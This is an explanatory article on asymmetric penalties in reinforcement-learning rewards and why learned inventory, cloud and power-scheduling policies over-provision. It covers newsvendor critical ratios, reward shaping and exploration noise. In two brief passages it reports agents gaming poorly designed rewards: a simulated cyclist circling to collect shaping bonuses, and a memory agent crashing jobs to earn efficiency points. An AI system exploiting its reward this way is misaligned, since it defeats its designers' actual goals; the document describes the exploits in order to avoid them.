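# Asymmetric penalties in reinforcement-learning rewards and over-provisioning by learned policies

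## What is an asymmetric penalty, and why do learned operating policies have one?

An asymmetric penalty is a scoring rule that penalizes an error in one direction more than an error of the same size in the other. Such rules appear wherever someone has to choose a quantity before knowing how much people will need, such as servers for tomorrow's traffic or generators for the evening peak. Providing too little usually does more damage than providing too much, so the rule penalizes shortages more heavily, and anyone who follows it well will keep something in reserve.

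Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a high score, now produces programs that make these decisions. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that by October 2025 was placing the restocking orders for every product that the Chinese retailer Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, across more than a million product-warehouse pairs. Such programs are usually scored with an asymmetric penalty, which leads them to hold spare capacity. The right amount of spare capacity, and whether a program holds more than that, depend on where the penalty came from and how it affected training.

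### The newsvendor problem

Banks faced this decision long before the software existed. A bank has to keep enough cash to meet withdrawals it cannot predict, but it cannot lend the cash it keeps. In *The mathematical theory of banking*, a paper read in 1886 and published in 1888, the economist Edgeworth used the statistics of many random withdrawals to work out the best reserve.

In operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations, this is called the newsvendor problem. A street seller buys the day's papers in the morning, then loses a sale for each copy too few and throws away each copy too many. According to Porteus (2008), in *The Newsvendor Problem*, the problem arises when the need is random, the decision comes before anyone learns the need, and the decision-maker knows what ordering too much or too little costs, which is the condition that causes trouble in practice.

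Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951) gave the problem its modern form in *Optimal Inventory Policy*. They added a "depletion penalty" to the ordinary costs of buying and storing goods, defined as the amount an organisation would pay to satisfy the demand it could not meet. Some earlier writers had worked from a preassigned probability of running out. Arrow and colleagues objected that choosing such a probability implicitly puts a value on the damage, and they wanted that value stated explicitly. They conceded that organisations other than purely commercial firms can estimate it "only in a broad way".

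### How a policy learns

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, deals with its surroundings step by step. At each step it observes a *state*, chooses an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. The surroundings then move to a new state, which depends partly on the action. The *policy* is the rule that leads from states to actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected sum of rewards over time, which Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, write as

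$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Stock ordering is a convenient example. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Amazon, splits the state into things the agent cannot influence, such as demand, and things it can, such as the number of units on the shelf. The action is the number of units to buy. In a simple version, the next period's stock is $y_{t+1} = \max(y_t - d_t + q_t, 0)$, which is current stock minus demand plus purchases, or zero if that total is negative.

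The split is useful because, if orders do not affect demand, an engineer can replay last season's demand against any ordering rule and calculate what the rule would have cost. An untrained policy makes terrible decisions, so engineers train it in this kind of simulator before they deploy it. Alibaba replays the most recent 90 days and aims to retrain every month and a half. The replay is imperfect because, when a product sold out, the record includes only what people bought, and the company has to extrapolate the remaining demand from the time the stock ran out.

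Pramono, Ren and Peng (2026), in *VERA*, took a similar approach to computer memory. Their agent raises or lowers a running program's memory limit by at most a tenth every two seconds. They trained it on 3,353 recordings of real jobs, then tested it on a live Google cluster. During training, an agent also makes random departures, called exploration noise, from the action it currently rates highest, because it would otherwise never find a better one.

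### Under-action, over-action and the penalty ratio

A service might have to choose its capacity for the next hour before it knows the demand, which is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. If the service provides 110 units and demand is 125, the 15 missing units are *under-action*. If demand is 95, the 15 spare units are *over-action*. Both terms describe the outcome of a single hour. *Over-provisioning* means regularly providing more than the expected 100 units, which is not by itself evidence of a problem.

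Suppose the penalty is 9 for each missing unit and 1 for each spare unit. The *penalty ratio*, the penalty for a missing unit divided by the penalty for a spare one, is then 9, the same ratio that Xie and colleagues use in their synthetic tests. A service that provides 100 units falls short in half of all hours and incurs an average penalty of about 80 an hour. If it provides 120, the average shortfall drops from 8 units to under 2, the average surplus grows from 8 to about 22, and the average penalty falls to about 37. At a penalty ratio of 1, the same increase would raise the average penalty from 16 to 23.

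The penalties are unequal because having too little has different consequences from having too much. When a scientific computing job runs out of memory, the operating system kills it and all its unsaved work is lost, whereas spare memory only wastes budget. For a retailer, Maggiar and colleagues list holding costs, the cost of capital and spoilage as consequences of too much stock, and missed sales and lost goodwill as consequences of too little. In some cases, having too much carries the larger penalty. A vendor who buys a newspaper for 5 and sells it for 7 loses 2 on a missed sale and 5 on an unsold copy, assuming that unsold copies are worthless. The ratio of the shortage penalty to the surplus penalty is 0.4, so the vendor should order less than the average demand. The servers, memory and power plants that reinforcement learning now controls mostly have ratios well above 1.

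### Three ways to write the penalty

The plainest way is a price for each missing unit and another for each spare one. With demand $D$ and capacity $q$, the penalty is

$$c_d \max(D - q, 0) + c_r \max(q - D, 0).$$

O'Reilly's *Asymmetric Penalty Functions, Perfect Capacity, and On Demand* defines the cost of cloud capacity in this way and generally assumes that $c_d$ exceeds $c_r$. For electricity, Pramita and O'Sullivan's *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) charges 12,533 dollars for each megawatt-hour of demand that the generators fail to serve and 500 dollars for each megawatt-hour of surplus output. The ratio of these charges is about 25, but this is not quite the penalty ratio for capacity, because a generator on standby has fuel and start-up costs even when it produces no surplus, and the reward counts those costs separately.

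A designer can instead set a fixed penalty for each violation. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates a cloud service in which the penalty is 0.01 per step for each running copy and 1.0 for each step in which the service misses its promised standard of speed or reliability. One violation, however severe, therefore carries the same penalty as running a hundred copies for one step.

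Because a flat charge ignores the size of a shortage, holding no capacity at all can be the cheapest choice. Suppose the service in the running example pays 1 an hour for every unit it holds, used or idle, plus a flat charge of 100 for any hour with a shortage. Among the capacities that cover demand in most hours, the cheapest is about 124 units, which costs about 136 an hour on average, while holding nothing costs only 100. If the charge rises to 1,000, the best capacity becomes about 149 units. Arrow and colleagues also allowed for the best stock to be zero. Their depletion penalty was $A + B(x - S)$ whenever demand $x$ exceeds stock $S$, where $A$ is a fixed charge for running out and $B$ is the price of each missing unit.

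Pramono and colleagues also make the penalty for running out of memory grow with the shortfall, from 2 points to 4. Running out while a job is active ends the episode, so the agent loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. They found that without this rule, an agent could gain overall by cutting memory sharply, crashing the job and then collecting points for efficiency. The lost future reward can be far larger than the explicit penalty, so the penalty alone can greatly understate the asymmetry. An efficient step earns up to 1 point, and with a discount factor of 0.99 (a common choice), a long run of such steps can be worth nearly 100 points.

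The remaining approach is to compute separate scores and add them up with weights. One cloud controller that Khilji and colleagues re-examined gives a weight of 0.90 to keeping the service agreement, 0.09 to the cost of resources and 0.01 to configuration changes. The first two weights differ by a factor of 10, but the penalty ratio also depends on how the designer scaled each score. Weights can also hide a real drawback. The controller changed its configuration roughly 1,500 times per test window, against 56 times for a simple threshold rule, but at a weight of 0.01 the difference barely affected the total. Khilji and colleagues would prefer the scores to be reported separately, so that each operator can apply their own weights.

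Alibaba's reward also has the weighted form. It weighs the share of days that end with a product out of stock against the average time a unit waits before sale. In one set of tests, cutting the stockout rate by one percentage point counted as much as cutting the average wait by about two days.

### The costs, the reward and the policy

A penalty in a reward is how a designer represents costs, and it can represent them poorly. It helps to distinguish three things: the *true costs*, which are the actual effects of a missing or spare unit on whoever bears them; the *reward as written*, which is a formula; and the *policy as trained*, which is the behaviour produced by a finite amount of learning on that formula.

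At Alibaba, all three differ. Xie and colleagues consider it hard to establish what a missing or spare item truly costs, especially because nobody directly observes the customers who would have bought a sold-out product. The company therefore bases the reward on stockout rate and waiting time. This reward is itself an approximation, because the average waiting time does not divide exactly into a contribution from each order. The policy comes as close to the optimum of that reward as the training method and data allow.

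Other designers tune their penalties. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a study of automatic scaling for small computing sites near the user, used weights from repeated trial runs guided by design priorities. The competing agents ranked the same under 81 combinations of weights, which is good evidence for the ranking but doesn't show whether any combination matches the actual cost of a shortage. Some designers deliberately depart from the real prices. Pramita and O'Sullivan, for example, raised the charge for surplus output from 500 dollars to 1,000 or 3,000 for part of their training runs.

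In the running example, suppose the true penalty ratio is 9. By the critical-ratio formula, the optimal capacity is about 126 units, which covers demand in nine hours out of ten. The 26 units above average demand are the *intended margin*, the provision above expected need that is optimal under the true costs. Suppose the designer, wanting to be safe, writes a ratio of 19 into the reward. The optimal capacity under that reward is about 133 units. If training then produces a policy that holds 140, the *excess margin*, which is any capacity beyond the intended margin, is about 14 units. Roughly half of this excess comes from the reward and the rest from training. An observer who sees only the policy sees 40 units above average demand and cannot tell how much of that is intended margin, how much comes from the reward, and how much comes from training.

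Engineers tend to call such a policy conservative. *Genetic Programming for Self-Adaptive Auto-Scaling of Microservices* (2026) says that the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud software, avoids violations through "conservative over-provisioning". In this sense, a learned policy's *conservative bias* is its systematic tendency towards over-action, which may consist of intended margin, excess margin or both. Zhang and colleagues use the word in the opposite sense, describing the same kind of autoscaler as scaling "conservatively" because it runs *fewer* copies than their learned agents.

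"Conservative" also has a technical meaning in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions. The agent cannot test unfamiliar actions, so it can easily overestimate their value. Methods such as conservative Q-learning therefore deliberately underestimate the value of actions that are rare in the record or absent from it. This does not inherently favor spare capacity. If the record comes from an operator who kept little in reserve, a policy learned this way will tend to keep little in reserve too.

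## How far should a given penalty ratio move a policy?

For a single decision with a penalty for each missing unit and each spare one, an exact formula gives the best margin from the penalty ratio and the uncertainty in demand. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of penalty and to decisions with lasting effects, but the best margin can change a lot.

### The critical ratio

Suppose the service already holds $q$ units and is considering one more. If demand exceeds $q$, the extra unit serves someone and saves the shortage penalty $c_d$. Otherwise it stands idle and costs the surplus penalty $c_r$. With $F(q)$ for the probability that demand is at most $q$, the extra unit changes the expected penalty by

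$$c_r F(q) - c_d\,(1 - F(q)).$$

At low capacity, demand nearly always exceeds $q$, so the change is negative and the unit is worth adding. Each further unit is less likely to be needed. The service should stop at the capacity $q^*$ where the two terms cancel:

$$F(q^*) = \frac{c_d}{c_d + c_r}.$$

The fraction on the right is the *critical ratio*. For a penalty ratio $r$, it equals $r/(r+1)$, so a penalty ratio of 9 gives a critical ratio of 0.9. Then $q^*$ is the 0.9 *quantile* of demand, the level that demand stays below with probability 0.9.

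When demand is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula becomes $q^* = \mu + z\sigma$, where $z$ depends only on the critical ratio. For a critical ratio of 0.9, $z$ is 1.28. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the formula gives these results:

| Penalty ratio | Critical ratio | Best capacity | Shortage rate | Average missing units | Average spare units |
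|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100 | 50% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 113 | 25% | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 126 | 10% | 0.9 | 26.6 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 133 | 5% | 0.4 | 33.3 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 147 | 1% | 0.07 | 46.6 |

Capacity rises slowly compared with the ratio. Raising the ratio elevenfold, from 9 to 99, adds only 21 units of capacity. The formula also works for ratios below 1. For example, a newspaper vendor with a ratio of 0.4 and the same demand should order about 89 papers.

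The rise is slow partly because very high demand is very rare under a normal distribution. If demand instead never falls below 80, and the amount above 80 follows an exponential distribution with mean 20, the overall mean is still 100 and the standard deviation still 20, but the upper tail is longer. The best capacities for the same five ratios are then 94, 108, 126, 140 and 172. Both distributions give the same best capacity at a ratio of 9, but the results differ by about 25 units at a ratio of 99. At high ratios, the best capacity therefore depends heavily on how often extreme demand occurs, which is the hardest part of the distribution to estimate.

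The service may also be able to add capacity only in fixed blocks. With blocks of 50 units and normal demand, every ratio from about 5.3 to about 1,250 leads to the same choice of 150 units, so a designer could get the ratio badly wrong without changing the policy.

The penalties in the formula can differ from the numbers in the reward. If a reward subtracts 1 for every unit held, used or idle, and 9 for every missing unit, an extra unit that serves someone avoids the penalty of 9 but still incurs the penalty of 1. The effective shortage penalty is therefore 8, and the best capacity is about 124 units. The difference can be much larger, as in one problem from *ORL* (Balaji, Bell-Masterson and colleagues, 2020), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning. The product in that problem costs 25, sells for 50, costs 0.5 a period to store and carries a penalty of 5 for each lost sale. The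 two explicit penalties have a ratio of 10, but a lost sale also forfeits the profit of 25, so without discounting the effective ratio is 30 to 0.5, or 60.

### Scale, uncertainty and foresight

Multiplying both penalties by ten doesn't change the best capacity, because the critical ratio stays the same. This holds only if the reward contains nothing else. If it also penalizes each configuration change, raising the other two penalties together makes that penalty relatively smaller, and the best policy will change the configuration more often.

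The margin is proportional to the uncertainty in demand. At a ratio of 9, halving the standard deviation to 10 halves both the margin, to about 13 units, and the average penalty, from 35 to about 18. If demand could be predicted exactly, the service would hold exactly that amount, whatever the ratio. The margin depends only on the uncertainty that remains after the policy has used all its information, so a service whose traffic doubles every afternoon needs no margin for that doubling if the policy's inputs include the time of day.

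Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) proved a more general version in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*. For any penalty that depends only on the size and direction of the error, the best margin depends on the penalty and on the spread and shape of the distribution, but not on its mean. A service with an average demand of 1,000 units and the same standard deviation of 20 should therefore also hold 26 spare units. A rule such as "keep 25% in reserve" is right only if uncertainty grows in proportion to demand.

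A safety margin can follow the current uncertainty or stay fixed at a level suited to average conditions. In calm periods, the fixed margin can do worse than no margin at all. If the standard deviation in the running example drops to 5 overnight, a margin of about 6 units gives an average penalty of 9 an hour, compared with 20 for no margin and 26 for the usual margin of 26 units. At a ratio of 9, the fixed margin has a higher average penalty than no margin whenever the standard deviation is below about 6.4. A policy that holds the right amount on average can therefore still hold far too much at night.

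### Learning a quantile from data

A program can approach the quantile without knowing the distribution of demand or calculating a probability, by adjusting its capacity to lower the average penalty on past data. This works because the quantile is the number that minimizes the average of a tilted linear penalty, as Koenker (2017) shows in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, which traces the idea back at least to Edgeworth in 1888. In *Regression Quantiles*, Bassett and Koenker (1978) extended the method to quantiles that depend on other known quantities, such as the hour of the day. With this extension, called quantile regression, a line fitted for the 0.9 quantile has about nine tenths of the observations below it.

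A policy that learns from a one-period asymmetric penalty does much the same thing with a neural network in place of the line. Maggiar and colleagues tested this on stock ordering with immediate delivery, a case with a known optimum. They trained an agent on 40,000 simulated products, giving it only the last 32 periods of each product's demand and not the distribution, the critical ratio or the form of the best policy. Its average reward was within 0.5% of what a rule using the true distribution earned. It matched the reward of a rule that used the formula and the correct family of distributions but estimated the parameters from the same 32 observations. In this simple setting, then, the penalty ratio moves a trained policy by about the amount the formula gives.

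Koenker points out that a quantile does not change when probability moves around on one side of it. If the worst tenth of hours became twice as severe, the best capacity at a ratio of 9 would still be 126, although the average penalty would rise. Some operators would want more capacity in that case, which means their costs are not linear.

### Other shapes of penalty

Standard forecasting methods minimize squared error, so they predict the mean and add no margin. Granger objected in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969) that the costs of errors in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and are often asymmetric.

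*Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing* (Newey and Powell, 1987) proposed an alternative that squares the errors but weights shortfalls and surpluses differently. Its estimates behave much like quantiles and are simpler to compute. Under this penalty, the best capacity is where the average shortfall, multiplied by the penalty ratio, equals the average surplus. In the running example, ratios of 1, 3, 9, 19 and 99 give capacities of 100, 109, 117, 123 and 134 units. These margins are smaller than those under a linear penalty, by about a third at a ratio of 9, because a high capacity produces many large surpluses and squaring penalizes those heavily too.

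The LINEX penalty, which the economist Hal Varian introduced in the 1970s in a study of property valuation, is roughly exponential on one side and roughly linear on the other. With the exponential side on shortages, it is

$$b\,\big[e^{a(D-q)} - a(D-q) - 1\big],$$

where $D$ is demand, $a$ sets the asymmetry and $b$ only sets the scale. The expected penalty is lowest when the average of $e^{a(D-q)}$ equals 1, and for normal demand this gives $q^* = \mu + a\sigma^2/2$. The margin now grows with the *square* of the standard deviation. With $a = 0.128$, LINEX matches the linear penalty at a standard deviation of 20, but the two diverge on either side of that value.

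| Penalty | Margin at standard deviation 10 | at 20 | at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 9 to 1 | 13 | 26 | 51 |
| Squared, 9 to 1 | 9 | 17 | 34 |
| LINEX, $a = 0.128$ | 6 | 26 | 102 |

LINEX's penalty ratio grows with the size of the error. At this setting, it penalizes a shortage of 10 units about 2.4 times as much as a surplus of 10, and a shortage of 40 about 39 times as much as a surplus of 40. It suits systems that can tolerate small shortages but not large ones, though it is sensitive to extremes. If demand has the long exponential tail described earlier, the average LINEX penalty at this setting is infinite at every capacity, so no best capacity exists. A policy trained on a finite record would still settle on a capacity, but the few highest demands in the record would largely determine it.

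With any of these shapes, an optimal policy will be off-centre. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, made this point about economic forecasters. In one survey, almost all of them had underestimated inflation. They may have been irrational, the period may have been unusual, or they may have been minimizing an asymmetric loss. Zellner showed how to estimate $a$ from the average error if the loss is known to be LINEX, but thought that past errors alone could not settle which explanation was right.

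### When giving up is cheapest

A flat charge for any shortage can make it cheapest to hold nothing, as in the earlier example with a charge of 100. The reason is easier to see if the flat charge is 1 and each unit of capacity has a price $c$. The expected cost is then

$$c\,q + P(D > q).$$

One more unit costs $c$ and slightly lowers the probability of a shortage. The first units lower it by almost nothing, because a service with 11 units is almost as certain to fall short as one with 10. The probability drops substantially only when capacity gets close to likely demand. The cost curve therefore rises as capacity increases from zero units, dips somewhere above 100 units and rises again, and the bottom of the dip may be higher than the cost at zero units.

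The earlier charges of 1,000 and 100, with capacity at 1 per unit, correspond to prices of 0.001 and 0.01 here. As the price rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the best capacity falls smoothly from about 149 units to about 129, then drops to zero at a price of about 0.0072.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulated cloud service, a violation reduces the reward as much as running 100 copies for a step. A policy would therefore earn more reward by giving up on acceptable service only if that service required more than 100 copies. A designer who made the service several times larger without changing the reward could unintentionally push the requirement above 100.

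A large enough penalty on each missing unit removes the problem. If the charge for capacity is 0.01 per unit, adding 0.02 for each missing unit to the flat charge raises the total penalty for holding no capacity to 3, and the best capacity returns to about 127. Purely linear penalties also have a giving-up point, but it is easier to see. It comes when the penalty for a missing unit is smaller than the charge for a unit of capacity. The course notes *Stochastic Inventory Control* (2009) rule this case out by assuming that the penalty for each unit of unmet demand exceeds the purchase price.

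### Decisions that carry over

Unlike a newspaper, most stock can still be sold the next day. If 20 units remain at the end of a period, the retailer has to store them but can sell them later, so buying them too early costs one period's storage rather than their whole price. Shortages can also have lasting effects, as when a crash ends all future work. The marginal comparison still holds if $c_d$ and $c_r$ include these later consequences, but their values then depend on what the policy will do next, which can make them hard to calculate.

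The answer stays simple when orders arrive immediately, each unit costs the same, and customers wait when the product is out of stock (a *backlog*). The best policy is then an *order-up-to* policy, also called a base-stock policy, which orders enough to raise stock to a target level $S$ when stock is below $S$, and otherwise orders nothing. *Stochastic Inventory Control* proves this by working backwards from the last period. The expected present and future cost is a bowl-shaped function of the stock level after ordering, with its minimum at $S$. Ordering optimally in each period preserves this shape for the period before it.

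A fixed cost for placing an order removes the bowl shape. The best policy then waits until stock falls below a lower level and orders enough to reach an upper one. Starting a power plant or a server also has a fixed cost, so a good policy for such equipment may run with extra capacity for a while after each start. An observer could mistake that extra capacity for a response to the shortage penalty.

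The target for the simple case is again a quantile, but the critical ratio changes. *Inventory management (revisted)*, another set of course notes, derives it for a problem that continues indefinitely:

$$F(S) = \frac{c_d - p\,(1-\gamma)/\gamma}{c_d + c_r}.$$

Here $p$ is the purchase price and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The new term is the cost of buying a unit now when the purchase could wait. If the running example is a stock problem with penalties of 9 and 1 and a purchase price of 10, the one-period formula gives 126 units. The target is about 125 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 116 with $\gamma = 0.9$. People who train reinforcement learning agents often choose the discount factor to make learning stable, but in a problem like this it also changes the margin.

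*Lead times*, the delays between ordering and delivery, enlarge the margin further. If an order takes three periods to arrive, the policy has to plan for total demand over four periods. With independent demand in each period, that total has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 40. If customers wait when stock runs out, the best target at a ratio of 9, counting units already on order, is about 451, so the margin doubles to 51 units with no change in the ratio. The effect is similar for any system that responds slowly, because the policy has to act on an older forecast.

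The formula is no longer exact when orders take time to arrive and customers leave instead of waiting. If customers wait, creating a backlog, a shortage only postpones demand, so the retailer must still supply the same total. If they leave, the shortage removes demand, and more stock than expected remains when the order arrives. The right target for a backlog therefore tends to be too high when sales are lost. Research that Maggiar and colleagues cite found that only about 17% of customers would delay a purchase when a product was out of stock, so lost sales are the more realistic assumption.

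Maggiar and colleagues measured how much the approximation reduces reward. They compared an agent that had to learn from past observations with two standard rules that were given the true demand distribution. The first was the order-up-to rule with the backlog target. The second was a *vector* base-stock rule, which sets a separate limit for each future period. A 1969 proof shows that the best policy never exceeds those limits. The agent's average reward was higher than that of the order-up-to rule by 0.8% at a lead time of two periods and by 5.7% at seven. Its advantage over the vector rule grew from 0.3% to 3.8%. Nobody knows how close the agent came to the true optimum because exact solutions are impractical even at lead times of two or three periods, according to Balaji and colleagues.

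These gaps matter less at high penalty ratios. Huh and colleagues proved in 2009 that the best order-up-to policy approaches the true optimum as the penalty for a lost sale grows. A retailer with a very high penalty rarely runs out, so it rarely matters whether a customer would wait or leave. The formula is less reliable for goods that spoil. In the same experiments, the target for non-perishable goods performed far worse than the learned policy when the shelf life was short. Each leftover unit may expire, so a surplus costs more than the storage charge.

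### Which changes to a reward leave the policy alone?

Designers often add terms to a reward to help an agent learn faster, a practice called *reward shaping*, but these terms can change what the agent should do. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle rider. Each step costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back then earn a net 1, so the rider can keep collecting reward by repeating them forever. Randløv and Alstrøm had encountered this problem in 1998, when their simulated cyclist rode in circles around the starting point.

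Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, to each state $s$, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem states that a policy is optimal with this addition if and only if it is optimal without it, because the added terms cancel along any path. The agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on entering a state $s'$ and gives back $\Phi(s')$ one step later, when discounting has made the two amounts equal in value. Over the whole run, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and no policy can affect that. (If the run ends, the potential of the final state has to be zero.) The bicycle's bonus fails because the rider never has to give it back when turning around.

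The result also applies to suboptimal policies. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) point out that every policy keeps the same distance from the optimum, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. They also credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975. Ng and colleagues proved a partial converse, that potential-based terms are the only additions guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies if the designer knows nothing about how actions lead to new states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

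An ordinary shortage penalty is not potential-based. Suppose the designer of the running example raises the charge for a missing unit from 9 to 19. This adds about 80 to the hourly penalty of a policy that holds 100 units, about 9 for one that holds 126, and about 4 for one that holds 133. A potential-based term would have changed all three totals by the same amount. Because these increases differ, the policies change rank, and the best capacity moves from 126 to 133. The optimum stays the same only in special cases, for instance when the service can foresee demand perfectly or can only add blocks of 50 units.

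A designer who only wants the agent to notice shortages sooner can use a potential instead. If the potential is minus 5 for each customer in the queue, the agent loses about 5 points whenever the queue grows by one and gets them back when it shrinks by one. This warns the agent early without changing the best capacity. De Moor, Gijsbrechts and Boute used potentials to train an agent that orders perishable goods. They derived the potentials from ordering rules that already worked well, to stabilize training and improve the resulting policy.

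## Why can a trained policy over-provision more than its reward asks?

During training, a policy makes some random moves, called exploration noise, which operators usually switch off before deployment. If a random move can cause an expensive shortage, spare capacity is worth more during training than afterwards. The policy can therefore learn to keep more spare capacity than it needs once deployed, even when the reward reflects the true costs exactly.

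The standard illustration is cliff walking, an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook to which Pramita and O'Sullivan compare their results. An agent has to cross a grid from one bottom corner to the other, and the squares between the two corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping into the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route takes 13 steps and runs along the edge. During training, however, the agent moves at random one step in ten. On ten squares of the edge route, a downward move is a fall, so the agent has about a 22% chance of falling on each crossing. It loses more than 20 points on average from those falls, while a detour along the far side of the grid loses it only 4.

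Two common learning methods find different routes. Sarsa estimates the value of what the agent really does, including the random moves, and learns the longer route. Q-learning estimates what each action would be worth if the agent acted perfectly from then on, so it learns the edge route and keeps falling off. While the random moves continue, Sarsa scores better. Once they stop, its detour is a waste of steps. (If the random moves fade out gradually during training, both methods end up with the edge route.)

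### Exploration noise acts like extra uncertainty

The same thing can happen to a capacity. Suppose that during training the service in the running example holds the capacity the policy chose plus a random amount with standard deviation $s$. A shortage now depends on demand and on this random amount together, so the best capacity to choose is no longer $\mu + z\sigma$ but

$$\mu + z\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}.$$

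With a penalty ratio of 9 and $s = 20$, this is 136 units instead of 126. When the noise stops, the extra 10 units are no longer needed, and they raise the average penalty from 35 to 39 an hour.

The size of the effect depends on the penalty ratio and on how predictable demand is. At a ratio of 1, $z$ is zero and the noise adds nothing, while at a ratio of 99 it adds 19 units. With perfect foresight the service needs no margin, but training with the same noise at a ratio of 9 would still lead it to hold 26 spare units.

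*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) calls it "fairly common" to learn with noise and then deploy without it. Using less noise brings the training objective closer to the deployed policy's performance but slows learning. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) measured the mismatch on a simulated swimmer with a limit on its costs, and found that the gap in cost between the noisy policy and its noise-free version grew with the noise.

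### Twice as many generators as needed

Pramita and O'Sullivan's October 2026 study tests this mechanism on power plants. The task, *unit commitment*, is to decide hour by hour which generators should be running. The data come from an Electric Power Research Institute competition and represent the Irish system, with 51 fuel-burning generators to schedule over 72 hours. Generators have minimum running and resting times and limits on how fast they can change their output. Every scheduler receives the demand, wind and solar output for all 72 hours in advance.

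The problem has no uncertainty, so an exact solver can find the best schedule or come very close. It proved its answer optimal, within its set tolerance, in 77 of 100 test cases, and the largest remaining gap was 0.46%. Its schedules run 12.9 generators on average, with a typical total capacity only 3% above the demand left after wind and solar. The reward therefore favors only a small margin, even though unserved energy costs about 25 times as much as surplus output.

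The study also includes a *merit-order rule*, which switches on the cheapest available generators until their capacity exceeds demand by a chosen margin. This margin is the rule's only parameter.

| Schedule | Average generators running | Fuel and start-up cost above optimum | Total cost above optimum, with unserved energy and surplus priced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 12.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Merit-order rule, no margin | 12.7 | 1.6% | 24% |
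| Merit-order rule, 20% margin | 15.1 | 7.1% | 10% |
| Best agent with the shaped reward | 25.6 | 41% | 55% |
| Agents with the solver's own costs as reward (PPO) | 27.6–29.3 | 44–46% | 48–52% |
| Agents with the solver's own costs as reward (DQN) | 25.1–29.9 | 39–55% | 176–705% |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts a policy's probabilities in small steps, using data from that same policy. DQN (deep Q-network) is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Across all settings, agents that learned from scratch ran about 25 to 32 generators and spent 39 to 64% more than the optimum on fuel and starts. They ran more generators when demand rose, but the level they varied around was about twice as high as it should have been. Leaving the cheapest 26 generators on for all 72 hours would have cost 63% more than the optimum.

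The two shaping terms in the main training reward that were not potential-based do not seem to explain the over-provisioning. They could have changed the optimal policy, but both penalized spare generators, so if anything they should have made the fleet smaller. When Pramita and O'Sullivan removed them and trained PPO on exactly the costs that the solver minimizes, the agents passed the study's reliability threshold in about 90% of cases instead of 71%, but ran just as many generators. Seven changes to the training settings didn't reduce the over-provisioning either.

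The agents also scored badly on the shaped reward they had trained on. With the random moves switched off, the merit-order rule beat every agent by a factor of about 1.6 to 5. So the excess came from training, not from an incentive in the reward.

Training seems to have influenced how many generators the agents ran. The number fell during the first 100,000 training steps and then levelled off, and policies that started with far fewer generators later drifted up towards the same level. Without this evidence, the agents might appear to have learned very little, because they finished close to the average of 25.5 generators that an untrained network runs when it gives each one an even chance of running.

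### Spare generators as insurance

Pramita and O'Sullivan argue that spare generators protect the agent from the effects of its own exploration. PPO gives each of the 51 generators its own probability of running, and training samples each decision separately, so a generator needed to meet demand can shut off at random. At 12,533 dollars per unserved megawatt-hour, losing 100 megawatts for an hour with nothing in reserve costs about 1.25 million dollars. Keeping a spare generator on typically costs 1,000 to 3,000 dollars an hour, so the same money would cover at least 400 hours.

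Independent dropouts make a large reserve worthwhile. If a schedule needs ten equal generators and each drops out one hour in ten, running exactly ten leaves a shortage in 65% of hours. Running 13 cuts that to about 3%.

Pramita and O'Sullivan added noise to the merit-order rule to see how large a fleet the noise could justify. They reversed each on-off decision with a fixed probability wherever the generator was free to change, then looked for the margin with the best reward. Under the shaped reward, the best fleet grew from 12.5 generators without noise to 19.5 at a reversal probability of 0.1 and 26.2 at 0.3. Most of the PPO agents ran close to the best number of generators for their level of noise. Their random draws differed from the policy's preferred decision with probability 0.27 to 0.43, and they ran 24 to 31 generators.

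This agreement is weak evidence on its own, because the cost curve is flat at high noise. At a probability of 0.1, the costs of all fleets from 19 to 28 generators are within 5% of each other. The flatness does help explain why the agents got stuck, since the reward hardly improves when a noisy agent drops a spare generator.

On the shaped reward, twelve PPO agents had costs 16 to 63% lower than the best merit-order rule with the same average noise. If the agents had failed to learn, they should have lost to the rule under noise too. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because their noise falls mainly on generators with a probability near one half, while the rule's noise affects essential generators as often as marginal ones. Still, the result suggests that the agents had learned the noisy problem reasonably well.

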